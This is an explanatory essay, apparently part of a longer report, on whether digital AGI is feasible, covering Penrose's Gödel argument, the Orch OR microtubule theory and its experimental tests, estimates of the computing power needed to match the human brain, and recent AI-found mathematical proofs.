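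In 1951, Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. There is no obvious reason why people, with their finite brains, should be able to solve every mathematical problem. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, also argues that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine.

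### From mathematics to microtubules

If Penrose's argument were sound, something in the brain would have to behave in a way no program could reproduce. Known physics has no obvious candidate, so Penrose looks to a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity. Hameroff suggested where in the cell such a process might occur.

Microtubules are hollow tubes, about 24 nanometres wide, that support the cell and act as tracks for moving materials around it. Their walls are made of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between slightly different shapes. In quantum theory, an object can also be in a combination of two states at once, called a superposition. Penrose and Hameroff propose that many tubulin molecules enter a shared superposition of different shapes.

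Standard quantum theory gives the probability of each result when someone measures a superposition, and treats the result as random. On Penrose's view, a large enough superposition collapses without any measurement. Each arrangement of mass curves space and time differently, and a combination of two curvatures is unstable:

collapse time ≈ ħ / E

Here ħ is a constant of quantum physics, and E is a gravitational energy that grows with the amount of mass in superposition and with how much the arrangements differ. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński give a collapse time of 500 milliseconds for a billion tubulins, which would involve about a thousand neurons if a tenth of the tubulin in each took part. With 20 times as many tubulins, the time would be about 25 milliseconds. Penrose and Hameroff call the process orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch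 OR.

The collapse would leave the tubulins in one pattern of shapes, which might then alter synapses in thousands of neurons at once. Penrose thinks the selection of that pattern is the non-computable step. The selection would be neither random nor something a program could calculate. But he wrote that the theory governing it "has yet to be discovered", and called his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable "admittedly far from conclusive".

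According to *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, an experiment refuted Lajos Diósi's related theory of collapse, which predicted that collapsing superpositions would give off radiation. Penrose's version remains possible because it does not predict this radiation.

### Consciousness or intelligence?

Orch OR is mainly a theory of consciousness, whereas the Gödel argument is about intelligence. Penrose suspects that all aspects of consciousness involve non-computable physics, but says he has been able to argue this only for understanding, which affects what people can do. Hameroff's interest in anaesthetics concerns awareness, which these drugs can remove.

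Chalmers treats simulating a person's behaviour, producing conscious experience and explaining that experience as separate problems. AGI requires only human abilities, so if a program could reproduce human behaviour, a digital AGI would be possible even if microtubules produced experience, though it might have no experiences. Chalmers also doubts that quantum events in microtubules explain experience any better than computation does.

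### Could a quantum state last long enough?

A superposition is fragile because anything that interacts with it can carry away information about which state it is in. Physicists call the resulting loss of quantum behaviour decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly a nearby ion would cause it in a microtubule:

decoherence time ≈ a³√(mkT) / (gNq²s)

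In this formula, a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, T is the temperature, N is the number of charges in superposition and s is the distance between their two possible positions. The other letters are physical constants and the charge of one ion. The superposition lasts longer if the ion is farther away or the two positions are closer together.

Tegmark calculated that the superposition would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, less than a hundred-billionth of the 25 milliseconds above. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would lose its superposition even faster, in 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, because about a million sodium ions would be in two places at once. Speech, thought and movement take much longer, between a hundredth of a second and a second.

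Hagan and colleagues agree that a neuron is unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but argue that Tegmark's microtubule estimate applies to the wrong model. Tegmark considered a wave of charge in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR, the superposition is between shapes of tubulin, which Hagan's team assumes are separated by about the size of an atomic nucleus, roughly ten million times less. The team also treated tubulin as a molecule with positive and negative ends instead of a lump of charge, and accounted for water weakening electrical forces.

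These changes raised the estimate to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. Hagan and colleagues reached 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds only by assuming that ordered water and a gel of actin, another protein in the cell's skeleton, shield whole bundles of microtubules. They suggest that energy from the cell could also help maintain the quantum state, much as a power supply maintains a laser beam.

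The very small separation is a weakness in the counter-estimate. A nucleus is tens of thousands of times narrower than an atom, so it is hard to see how a synapse could respond to such a small difference in a protein's shape. If the two shapes differed by the width of an atom, the revised formula would give only about 10⁻⁸ seconds.

Hagan and colleagues also object that Tegmark's formula predicts faster decoherence at lower temperatures, whereas quantum states usually last longer when cold. *Quantum Models of Mind* replies that this criticism gets the relevant temperature range wrong. Both estimates come from calculations, and no one has measured a superposition of tubulin shapes in a neuron.

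Even a long-lasting quantum state would have to affect ordinary nerve signals. Tegmark argues that the state would decohere as soon as it did. Hagan's team suggests that the gel repeatedly forms and dissolves, protecting the quantum state while it is there and letting the result out when it dissolves. Penrose accepts that spreading one quantum state across many neurons is a "fundamental problem" for the theory.

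### Light and energy in microtubules

Recent experiments have looked for simpler quantum effects. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it as fluorescence. In *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues calculated that more than 100,000 tryptophans in a microtubule could act together and emit light more strongly than they would separately, an effect called superradiance. Their experiments confirmed the predicted increase in the proportion of absorbed light re-emitted as fluorescence.

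This is evidence for a collective optical effect in a biological structure, but not for a lasting superposition of tubulin shapes. Penrose made a similar distinction in 1996, when he wrote that an earlier model of superradiance in microtubules might be part of what Orch OR needed but did not provide the right kind of quantum coherence. The experiment also used ultraviolet light to excite the tryptophans, so it does not show whether anything similar happens in a working neuron.

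*Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) modelled these networks over picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. In a perfectly regular microtubule, the superradiant state spread across the whole structure. Adding irregularities broke that state into small patches. Real proteins are never perfectly regular, so this result makes long-range quantum effects less likely.

Anaesthetics can change how energy moves between tryptophans. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which energy travelled 6.6 nanometres through microtubules in solution, but only 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. All three distances are shorter than a single tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres long. The result shows that the drugs affect tubulin, but the energy could hop from one molecule to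 the next without any long-range quantum state.

*Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) describes microtubules as an "interesting but unresolved photophysical candidate" for a biological quantum effect. It treats quantum computation on the scale of thought as a separate, speculative claim.

### A drug that delays unconsciousness in rats

If anaesthetics work partly through microtubules, a drug that stabilizes microtubules might make anaesthetics less effective. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this with epothilone B, which can enter the brain. They gave rats 4% isoflurane and measured how long each rat took to stop turning over when placed on its back. *Conscious active inference II*, from the same laboratory, reports that the rats took 69 seconds longer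 on average after receiving epothilone B. This is a large effect, 1.9 times the typical variation between measurements.

Later work in mice broadly repeated the result with other drugs that act on microtubules, according to *Quantum theories of consciousness*. Cancer patients who had received microtubule-stabilizing chemotherapy were also slightly resistant to anaesthesia, though most of those drugs enter the brain poorly.

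*A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) takes such findings as support for a quantum basis of consciousness. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* also defends this view, arguing that no known receptor fully explains how anaesthetics work. But microtubules carry materials to synapses and help maintain neurons' shape, so stabilizing them could change the response to isoflurane through ordinary cell biology. The rat experiment is therefore evidence that microtubules influence anaesthesia, and Orch OR is only one possible explanation.

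A more specific test would compare many anaesthetics at different doses. If Orch OR is right, stronger anaesthetics should suppress the quantum signals in microtubules at lower concentrations. *Quantum theories of consciousness* notes that so far only computer models have shown this pattern. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes checking whether clinical doses reduce the collective fluorescence that Babcock's team measured. Even a reduction could have an ordinary chemical explanation, because a drug that binds near a tryptophan may change its fluorescence.

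Another approach would compare isotopes of an anaesthetic gas. Isotopes are versions of the same element with almost identical chemistry but sometimes different nuclear spin, a quantum property. If two isotopes differed greatly in strength as anaesthetics, the difference would be hard to explain by ordinary chemistry. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* describes such proposals as still conceptual, and finds no demonstration of quantum processing by microtubules in living tissue.

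### A quantum brain could still be computable

People often combine three claims that need separate evidence.

| Claim | State of the evidence | What it would mean for digital AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum effects occur in microtubules | Good evidence for a collective optical effect, but not for long-lasting superpositions | Nothing by itself |
| The brain uses those effects to compute | No one has shown this in living tissue | Simulating a brain might take far more computing power |
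| The computation is non-computable | Penrose's disputed argument, with no physical theory yet | A digital computer could not reproduce all of human understanding |

The second claim does not imply the third, because an ordinary computer can compute every function that a quantum computer can. A quantum computer's basic unit, the qubit, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. An ordinary computer can simulate n qubits by storing a list of 2ⁿ numbers and updating it at each step, as precisely as the task requires. Ten qubits need 1,024 numbers, while 50 need about a million billion. The simulation may therefore become too slow to be practical, but an ordinary computer could still complete it with enough time and memory.

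Quantum randomness does not prevent an ordinary computer from reproducing a quantum system's behavior, because a computer with a source of random numbers can produce each result with the same probability. Its answers would not match those of a particular brain on a given day, but two runs of the same brain would differ in the same way.

A non-computable function is one that no program can calculate, even with unlimited time and memory. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Orch OR would rule out digital AGI only if the collapse of a superposition let the brain calculate a non-computable function and general intelligence depended on that ability. Penrose argues that the missing physics must be even more powerful than a computer with a device that solves the halting problem.

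Experiments on microtubules could not establish this directly, because a program can reproduce any finite set of measurements by listing the results. Penrose suggests that physicists would have to confirm a new theory in other ways and then prove mathematically that it is non-computable. Until someone proposes such a theory, even clear evidence of quantum computing in neurons would leave the third claim without physical support.

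### What AI proofs mean for mathematical insight

A proof found by an AI cannot directly refute the Gödel argument, because a program can eventually find any proof that exists in a formal system by trying every possible proof in turn. But for a difficult theorem this search would take far too long, and Penrose thought that people avoid it through understanding, which he argued computers do not have.

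That makes the performance of real machines relevant. In 1996 Penrose wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could hold an easy, intelligent-sounding conversation. AI systems now do this. He also expected careful questioning to show that most computers lack understanding, and gave as an example chess problems where people could use understanding and computers failed.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to difficult tasks. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians can restate as a P-sentence, the type of statement Penrose's argument is about.

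One possible defence is that these systems borrowed their understanding from the human mathematicians whose work they learned from. Penrose argued similarly that if a program stored every answer a person would ever give, whoever wrote those answers would need understanding to get them right. But a list of existing answers can't contain a proof that nobody has found. Human mathematicians also learn from earlier work, and their new ideas are still their own.

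The AI proofs therefore show that a digital computer can do original mathematics at the highest level. Human mathematicians might still use non-computable physics, but their ability to prove difficult theorems is no longer good evidence that they do.

Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, still argues that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside computers' logic. Mathematicians do prove some truths about whole numbers that don't follow from the usual axioms of arithmetic, but they do so by using stronger axioms, which a computer can use too. Gödel's theorem implies that no single consistent program can prove every true P-sentence, but nobody has shown that people can prove them all either.

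## How much computing power would AGI need if neurons compute internally?

Unless neurons rely on non-computable physics, a computer can in principle reproduce whatever they do. The computing power this takes depends on how much of the activity inside a neuron affects what the brain can do. Researchers usually measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

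Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to perform any mental task a human brain can, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

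All these figures apply only with the right software, which may be very hard to create. They are also estimates of how much computing power would be enough, and a more efficient design than the brain's might need less.

### Counting signals at synapses

The usual method multiplies the number of synapses by how often each one receives a spike and by the number of operations needed to reproduce the effect. Carlsmith's low and high figures are:

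10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 operation = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 operations = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

These firing rates are low because spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites an estimate that if neurons in the cortex each fired an average of 1.8 times per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

Modeling a spike's effect at a synapse takes one operation if the spike simply adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. A hundred operations would leave room to model how that effect rises and fades. Carlsmith allows a similar amount for learning, partly because the standard way of training artificial networks takes only about twice as much computing per step as running them.

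The method assumes that a silent synapse requires no computation. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one operation per update.

Processes inside the cell enter the estimate indirectly, because Carlsmith reasons that they can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals a cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore simplify or leave out everything else.

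The small amount of information passing between neurons does not prove that little computing happens inside them, so the model could still need a lot of computing power. A short answer can take a great deal of work. For example, finding the two prime factors of one number about 800 bits long took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core, though neurons presumably don't factor large numbers.

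### What different model neurons cost

A simulation also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith scales up five models of this process to a brain of 100 billion neurons.

| Model of one neuron | What it includes | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit | One basic function, applied every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | Two equations that reproduce many patterns of firing | 13,000 | About 10¹⁵ |
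| Hodgkin–Huxley model | The flow of different ions through the membrane, with no branches | 1.2 million | About 10¹⁷ |
| Deep-network model of a cortical cell | Whatever a large network needs to predict each spike | About 10¹⁰ | About 10²¹ |
| Detailed biophysical model | The voltage in each small segment of the dendrites | Perhaps 10¹³ | Perhaps 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model probably includes more detail than the brain's abilities require, and uses it as the high estimate. The last row is especially uncertain. It comes from a report that the deep network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated.

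The fourth row gives the main evidence that reproducing the computation inside neurons could take a great deal of computing power. It uses the network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained to imitate a simulated rat cell. Carlsmith gave the result limited weight in 2020, partly because a smaller network might do the same job.

Spieler and colleagues later built a smaller model than Beniaguev's, with 53,000 parameters instead of roughly 10 million. Beniaguev's network uses each parameter about once per simulated millisecond. If Spieler's model does the same, the total for the brain falls from about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to about 10¹⁹. The 8,000-parameter version would lower it to about 2 × 10¹⁸.

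These totals are probably still too high, because they are calculated as if every neuron were a large pyramidal cell. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few synapses. Applying the 53,000-parameter model only to the cortex's 16 billion neurons would take roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, so dendrites could raise the estimate substantially, but the case for 10²¹ FLOP/s is much weaker than it was in 2020.

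### Why branches can be cheap

Dendrites can let a neuron compute more without adding much arithmetic. In Carlsmith's example, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs about 1,000 operations to add them up and another 10 to apply its function.

Now suppose the neuron has ten branches with 100 inputs each, and every branch applies its own function before passing on its result:

- **Branches:** 10 × (100 additions + 10 operations for the function) = 1,100
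- **Cell body:** 10 additions + 10 operations for the function = 20
- **Total:** 1,120

The branches therefore add only 11% to the number of operations.

The increase is small because a dendrite is shaped like a tree. Each input enters on one branch, and each branch sends a single result towards the cell body. Ten units in an ordinary artificial network would need about 10,000 additions, because each would add up all 1,000 inputs.

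The number of inputs also limits how many branches of the tree can usefully apply their own function. Each extra branch adds 11 operations, so even a neuron with a separate branch for each of its 1,000 inputs would need only 12,010 operations, about 12 times as many as the point neuron.

This argument depends on three assumptions:

- **Branches mostly work separately.** Spikes that travel back from the cell body can affect many branches at once. A model might then have to calculate how branches influence one another, although the shape of the tree still limits this.
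- **Each function is simple.** Ten operations may not be enough for an NMDA spike, since NMDA receptors were what made Beniaguev's simulated cell so hard to imitate.
- **The point neuron also processes all its inputs at every step.** If the simulation skips silent synapses, the branches become relatively much more expensive.

The third assumption matters most for Carlsmith's estimate, which skips silent synapses. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second. On average, one spike arrives per millisecond, so a point neuron updated every millisecond needs about 11 operations per update. A neuron with 100 branches that each apply their own function every millisecond would need about 1,100 operations per update, 100 times as many.

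For 100 billion neurons, that comes to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same as the Hodgkin–Huxley estimate. A program might need less if it updated each branch only when its inputs changed. So even when the tree argument fails in this way, the total would go far beyond Carlsmith's range only if each branch did something much more complicated.

### How much could chemistry add?

Carlsmith cites Bhalla's 2014 estimate that chemical processes perform about a million computations per second in each neuron. For the whole brain, this gives:

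10⁶ computations per second × 10¹¹ neurons = 10¹⁷ computations per second

If a computer could reproduce each chemical computation with one floating-point operation, simulating the chemistry would take as much computing power as the Hodgkin–Huxley model. But a chemical computation may not correspond to exactly one operation. If each took 100, the total would be 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

One reason to expect a low figure is that much of a cell's chemistry takes seconds or minutes, and slow processes generally do less computing per second than fast ones. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 important chemical concentrations, and a computer updates each one once a second using ten operations. That would take 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

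However, some forms of synaptic plasticity develop slowly but depend on whether two neurons fired within a few milliseconds of each other. If the computer had to update all 1,000 concentrations every millisecond, the total would rise to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

A slow process can also involve a huge number of parts. A human cell contains about 10 billion proteins, according to a 2015 blog post by the computer scientist Tim Dettmers. Simulating the brain with one operation per second for each protein would take 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is probably unnecessary, because many of the proteins are copies of one another and a cell's response usually depends on how many copies are active. One number can therefore stand for thousands of molecules. The total could be much higher only if cells stored different information in individual molecules, as theories of RNA memory propose.

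Those theories would probably increase the need for memory more than the need for arithmetic. If each of 100 billion neurons stored 125 kilobytes in a million marks on its DNA, the brain would hold about 12.5 petabytes. The synaptic weights would take only 0.1 to 1 petabyte at one byte per synapse. But a computer would not need to keep all the molecular data in fast, expensive memory if neurons took seconds or minutes to read it. About 500 hard drives of 25 terabytes could hold the data.

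### A ceiling from the brain's energy supply

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which has to power its synapses, dendrites and molecules. We can therefore estimate its maximum computing power without knowing where the computing happens.

The estimate uses Landauer's principle, a result from physics about the cost of erasing information. A computer that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the answer, 8, has lost information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. The principle sets the minimum energy that must pass into the surroundings for each bit erased:

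minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits. A computer with the brain's energy supply could therefore perform at most about 10²¹ such operations per second. Existing designs for multiplying 8-bit numbers erase about 500 bits each time, which would lower the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

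But this is not a strict limit on the computing power needed to match a brain. In principle, any computation can avoid erasing information. If the computer keeps the 3 as well as the 8, for example, it can recover the 5. The brain's basic operations might also be so unlike arithmetic that each would take many floating-point operations to reproduce.

Carlsmith therefore relies more on evidence that the brain is far from the physical limit. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. The brain is also warm, noisy and dependent on diffusion, which makes computing without erasure difficult. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that matching the brain would take fewer floating-point operations than the number of bits the brain could erase.

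Evidence about spikes is less helpful if much of the brain's computing is molecular, because molecules can be far more efficient. When a cell translates RNA into protein, it uses only about ten times the Landauer minimum. Rough estimates suggest that the brain spends 40% of its energy, or 8 watts, on things other than signalling. If all of that went into molecular computing at ten times the minimum, the brain could erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits per second. This is a very generous estimate, since much of that energy goes into maintaining the cell. If one floating-point operation is enough to reproduce each erased bit, matching the brain's molecular computing would take fewer than 10²¹ operations per second.

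### Dettmers's case that AGI is far off

In the July 2015 post, Dettmers used processes inside neurons to argue that AGI was much further away than many people thought. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that computers would match the brain's computing power by about 2020 and that human-level AI would follow by 2030. Dettmers objected that Kurzweil had counted only spikes and synapses. Also counting dendritic spikes made each neuron more like a small image-recognition network and raised the estimate of the brain's computing power to 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

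That was almost two million times the 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Dettmers gave for the fastest computer of 2013 on practical tasks. He called the estimate a lower bound because it left out proteins, gene regulation and much else. He concluded that a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and transforms the world, was unlikely this century.

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the number was far too high. The calculation behind it was roughly:

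86 billion neurons × 200 steps per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 moments) × (250 branches × 5 moments)

The "moments" are recent points in time that still affect the neuron. Byrnes had three objections:

- **Synapses and branches.** The formula multiplies 10,000 synapses by 250 branches, as if each synapse needed a separate calculation with every branch. But a synapse sits on only one branch, and the rest of the cell needs only that branch's overall result. Adding the two numbers gives 10,250 calculations instead of 2.5 million.
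- **Time.** The formula combines five moments at the synapse with five at the branch, which multiplies the cost by 25. A program could instead keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it at each step.
- **Silent synapses.** Most synapses have not received a spike recently, so a program could skip them. Byrnes thought this would save roughly another factor of ten.

Together, these changes would cut the figure by a factor of about 50,000, to roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Byrnes offered this only as a criticism of the 10²¹ figure and deferred to Carlsmith for a positive estimate. The first objection repeats the tree-structure argument, and Spieler's much smaller model later used the second idea. Skipping silent synapses may save more computation than Byrnes allowed, because if the average neuron fires once a second, only one synapse in 200 receives a spike in any one step.

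### The cost of the algorithm and the cost of the biology

Byrnes also replied more generally that AGI would need enough computing power to run the brain's algorithm, not to simulate the biology that runs it. This reply applies to the proteins and genes that Dettmers left out. Byrnes described it as an intuition, not a rigorous argument.

Simulating the molecules that carry out a computation could take far more computing power than doing the computation directly. A computer can add 6 and 2 in one operation, but simulating every molecule that adds them in Akhlaghpour's model of RNA computing would take an enormous amount of computing power. Henry Markram, who led a large brain-simulation project, has estimated that simulating the whole brain at the molecular level in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s.

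The same mistake is possible with a computer chip. Carlsmith considers the V100, an Nvidia AI chip with about 20 billion transistors that runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle, which gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

There is some evidence of a similar gap in the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Scaling up deep networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec instead estimated the computing power needed for two of the retina's tasks, detecting edges and motion, which scales up to 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The estimates differ partly because Moravec left out other tasks, such as adapting to changes in light.

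Carlsmith also made an estimate based on an AI program that recognizes objects in images about as accurately as people do on a standard test. The program uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images per second. If fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and the task occupies 1% of the brain's visual cortex, then scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

This approach assumes nothing about what happens inside neurons, but the 1% is little more than a guess. Carlsmith compares estimating it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?"

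Dettmers anticipated the idea that engineers might find algorithms that need less computation, and called it naive. He argued that brains use so much energy that evolution must have made them extremely efficient. But evolution favored brains that used less energy, not brains that could be simulated with fewer floating-point operations. A chemical reaction that takes almost none of a cell's energy may take many operations to simulate, and a precise multiplication that is easy for a chip may be difficult for a cell. The brain's efficiency is therefore a good reason to doubt that engineers can easily match it on 20 watts, but a weaker reason to think they need 10²¹ FLOP/s.

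Dettmers also attributed almost all of the brain's computing to the cerebellum. A few people are born without one, and some reportedly have only mild intellectual impairment or none, although others are severely affected. If those reports are right, much of the computing in Dettmers's estimate may be unnecessary for general intelligence.

Neither writer has changed sides. Dettmers later went further, writing that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers" because chips were close to limits on heat and signal speed. Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) again starts from "the physical reality of computation". The following month, *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* described Dettmers's work on open coding agents at the research institute Ai2. In December 2025, Byrnes added a note to the 2021 reply, withdrawing support for many details in the introduction but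 expressing more confidence than ever in the criticism of the 10²¹ figure.

### What current hardware can do

In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Existing machines therefore covered the range Carlsmith found plausible.

Hardware has improved a lot since then. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI, and newer chips are faster.

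| FLOP/s needed | Where the figure comes from | H100s needed at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 1 |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's plausible range; Bhalla's chemical estimate at one operation each | 100 |
| 10¹⁹ | Spieler's 53,000-parameter model, applied to every neuron | 10,000 |
| 10²¹ | Dettmers's estimate; Beniaguev's network, applied to every neuron | 1 million |
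| 10²⁴ | Detailed biophysical model | 1 billion |

In 2024 the AI company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, with a combined peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s is only ten times that, so even if it is correct, it no longer puts AGI out of reach for the century. But real programs run well below peak speed, and a cluster spends much of its time moving data between chips.

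A high computing requirement would still affect how useful AGI would be. A million H100s could run only one copy of an AGI that needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, but could in principle run a million copies of one that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. One H100 might perform enough operations per second to match a brain, but it has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take between 1,250 and 12,500 H100s.

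Training an AI system also takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to train. A computer fast enough to run AGI might therefore be much too slow to train it.

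## Do today's AI systems show that simple units are enough?

AI systems made of simple units already do much of what people once thought only human intelligence could do. If a network of such units can prove a hard theorem, then proving hard theorems does not require dendritic spikes, memory molecules or any other machinery inside the unit, even if brains use such machinery to do it.

The argument covers only abilities that AI systems already have. A system's failure at a task is much weaker evidence than a success, because a larger or better-trained network of the same units might still be able to do it.

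### What AI could do by late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that dozens of people compiled it within about a day. Several independent programs accepted the proof, and two others confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

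Few experts had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant fields, and he had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Alpöge is an expert, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone. People played a smaller part in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026, which showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Human experts have also worked through an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis,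 according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

AI has also solved less famous problems in large numbers. In October OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once, as Williams reports.

Artificial networks can now solve problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century, which is hard to reconcile with some earlier criticism. The neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that these networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain does, and that biological detail would help them do so. They may still reason by a different process from the brain's.

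### How simple are the units?

Large language models are generally transformers, networks built from layers of simple units and a mechanism called attention. Companies do not publish the full designs of their latest models, but nothing suggests that these contain an equivalent of dendritic spikes. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) cautions that transformers do have structure, since they stack many blocks with attention and feed-forward parts. Much of their complexity is in this arrangement.

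Attention does include one operation that a point neuron lacks, because it multiplies one changing signal by another instead of by a fixed weight. Simple units can do this too if their function f squares its input, because:

x × y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For 3 and 5, this gives (64 − 4) / 4 = 15. One unit squares the sum, another squares the difference, and a third combines the results using weights of ¼ and −¼. Point neurons can therefore do the multiplication that attention provides, though attention makes it more convenient.

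### Why simple units can imitate complex ones

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. It states that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as required, provided that it has enough units and its inputs stay within a fixed range. With one input x, the network computes:

output = c₁f(w₁x + b₁) + c₂f(w₂x + b₂) + … + c_N f(w_N x + b_N)

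Each term is the output of one point neuron multiplied by a weight c. Two such neurons can imitate the dendrite in the earlier exclusive-or table if one fires above 0.5, the other fires above 1.5, and the second's output is subtracted from the first's. A total input of 1 activates only the first neuron, so the result is 1, while a total of 2 activates both and they cancel out. The result is therefore a bump between 0.5 and 1.5. Many bumps side by side, each with its own height, can approximate any smooth curve, much as the bars of a chart can follow the outline of a hill.

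The theorem puts no limit on how many units this takes. If the bumps divide each input's range into ten steps, one input needs 10 bumps, two need 100, and 20 need 10²⁰. A better design can be much smaller. To solve 10-bit parity, a network with a separate hidden unit for each pattern containing an odd number of 1s would need 512 hidden units, but the counting method described earlier needs eleven neurons in total.

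Real neurons also respond differently depending on what has happened to them before. Two functions can describe this:

new state = G(old state, input)

output = H(new state)

The state could include voltages, calcium levels or the settings of molecules. If G and H are continuous, networks of simple units can approximate both. Feeding the state back in at the next step produces a recurrent network that imitates the neuron. Spieler and colleagues' model of a pyramidal cell works in much the same way, with about 20 internal values as its state. Small errors can build up from step to step, so in general the imitation is accurate only for a limited time. The errors matter less if the state fades quickly, as it seems to in the pyramidal cell.

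A molecule that stays switched on for years also has a simple equivalent. Suppose a unit fires when its input exceeds 0.5 and excites itself with a weight of 1. A brief input turns it on, and it stays on until another input inhibits it. Like Crick's molecular switch, it stores one bit, so a network could hold one of the 21-bit coordinates from Gallistel's ant calculation in 21 of these units.

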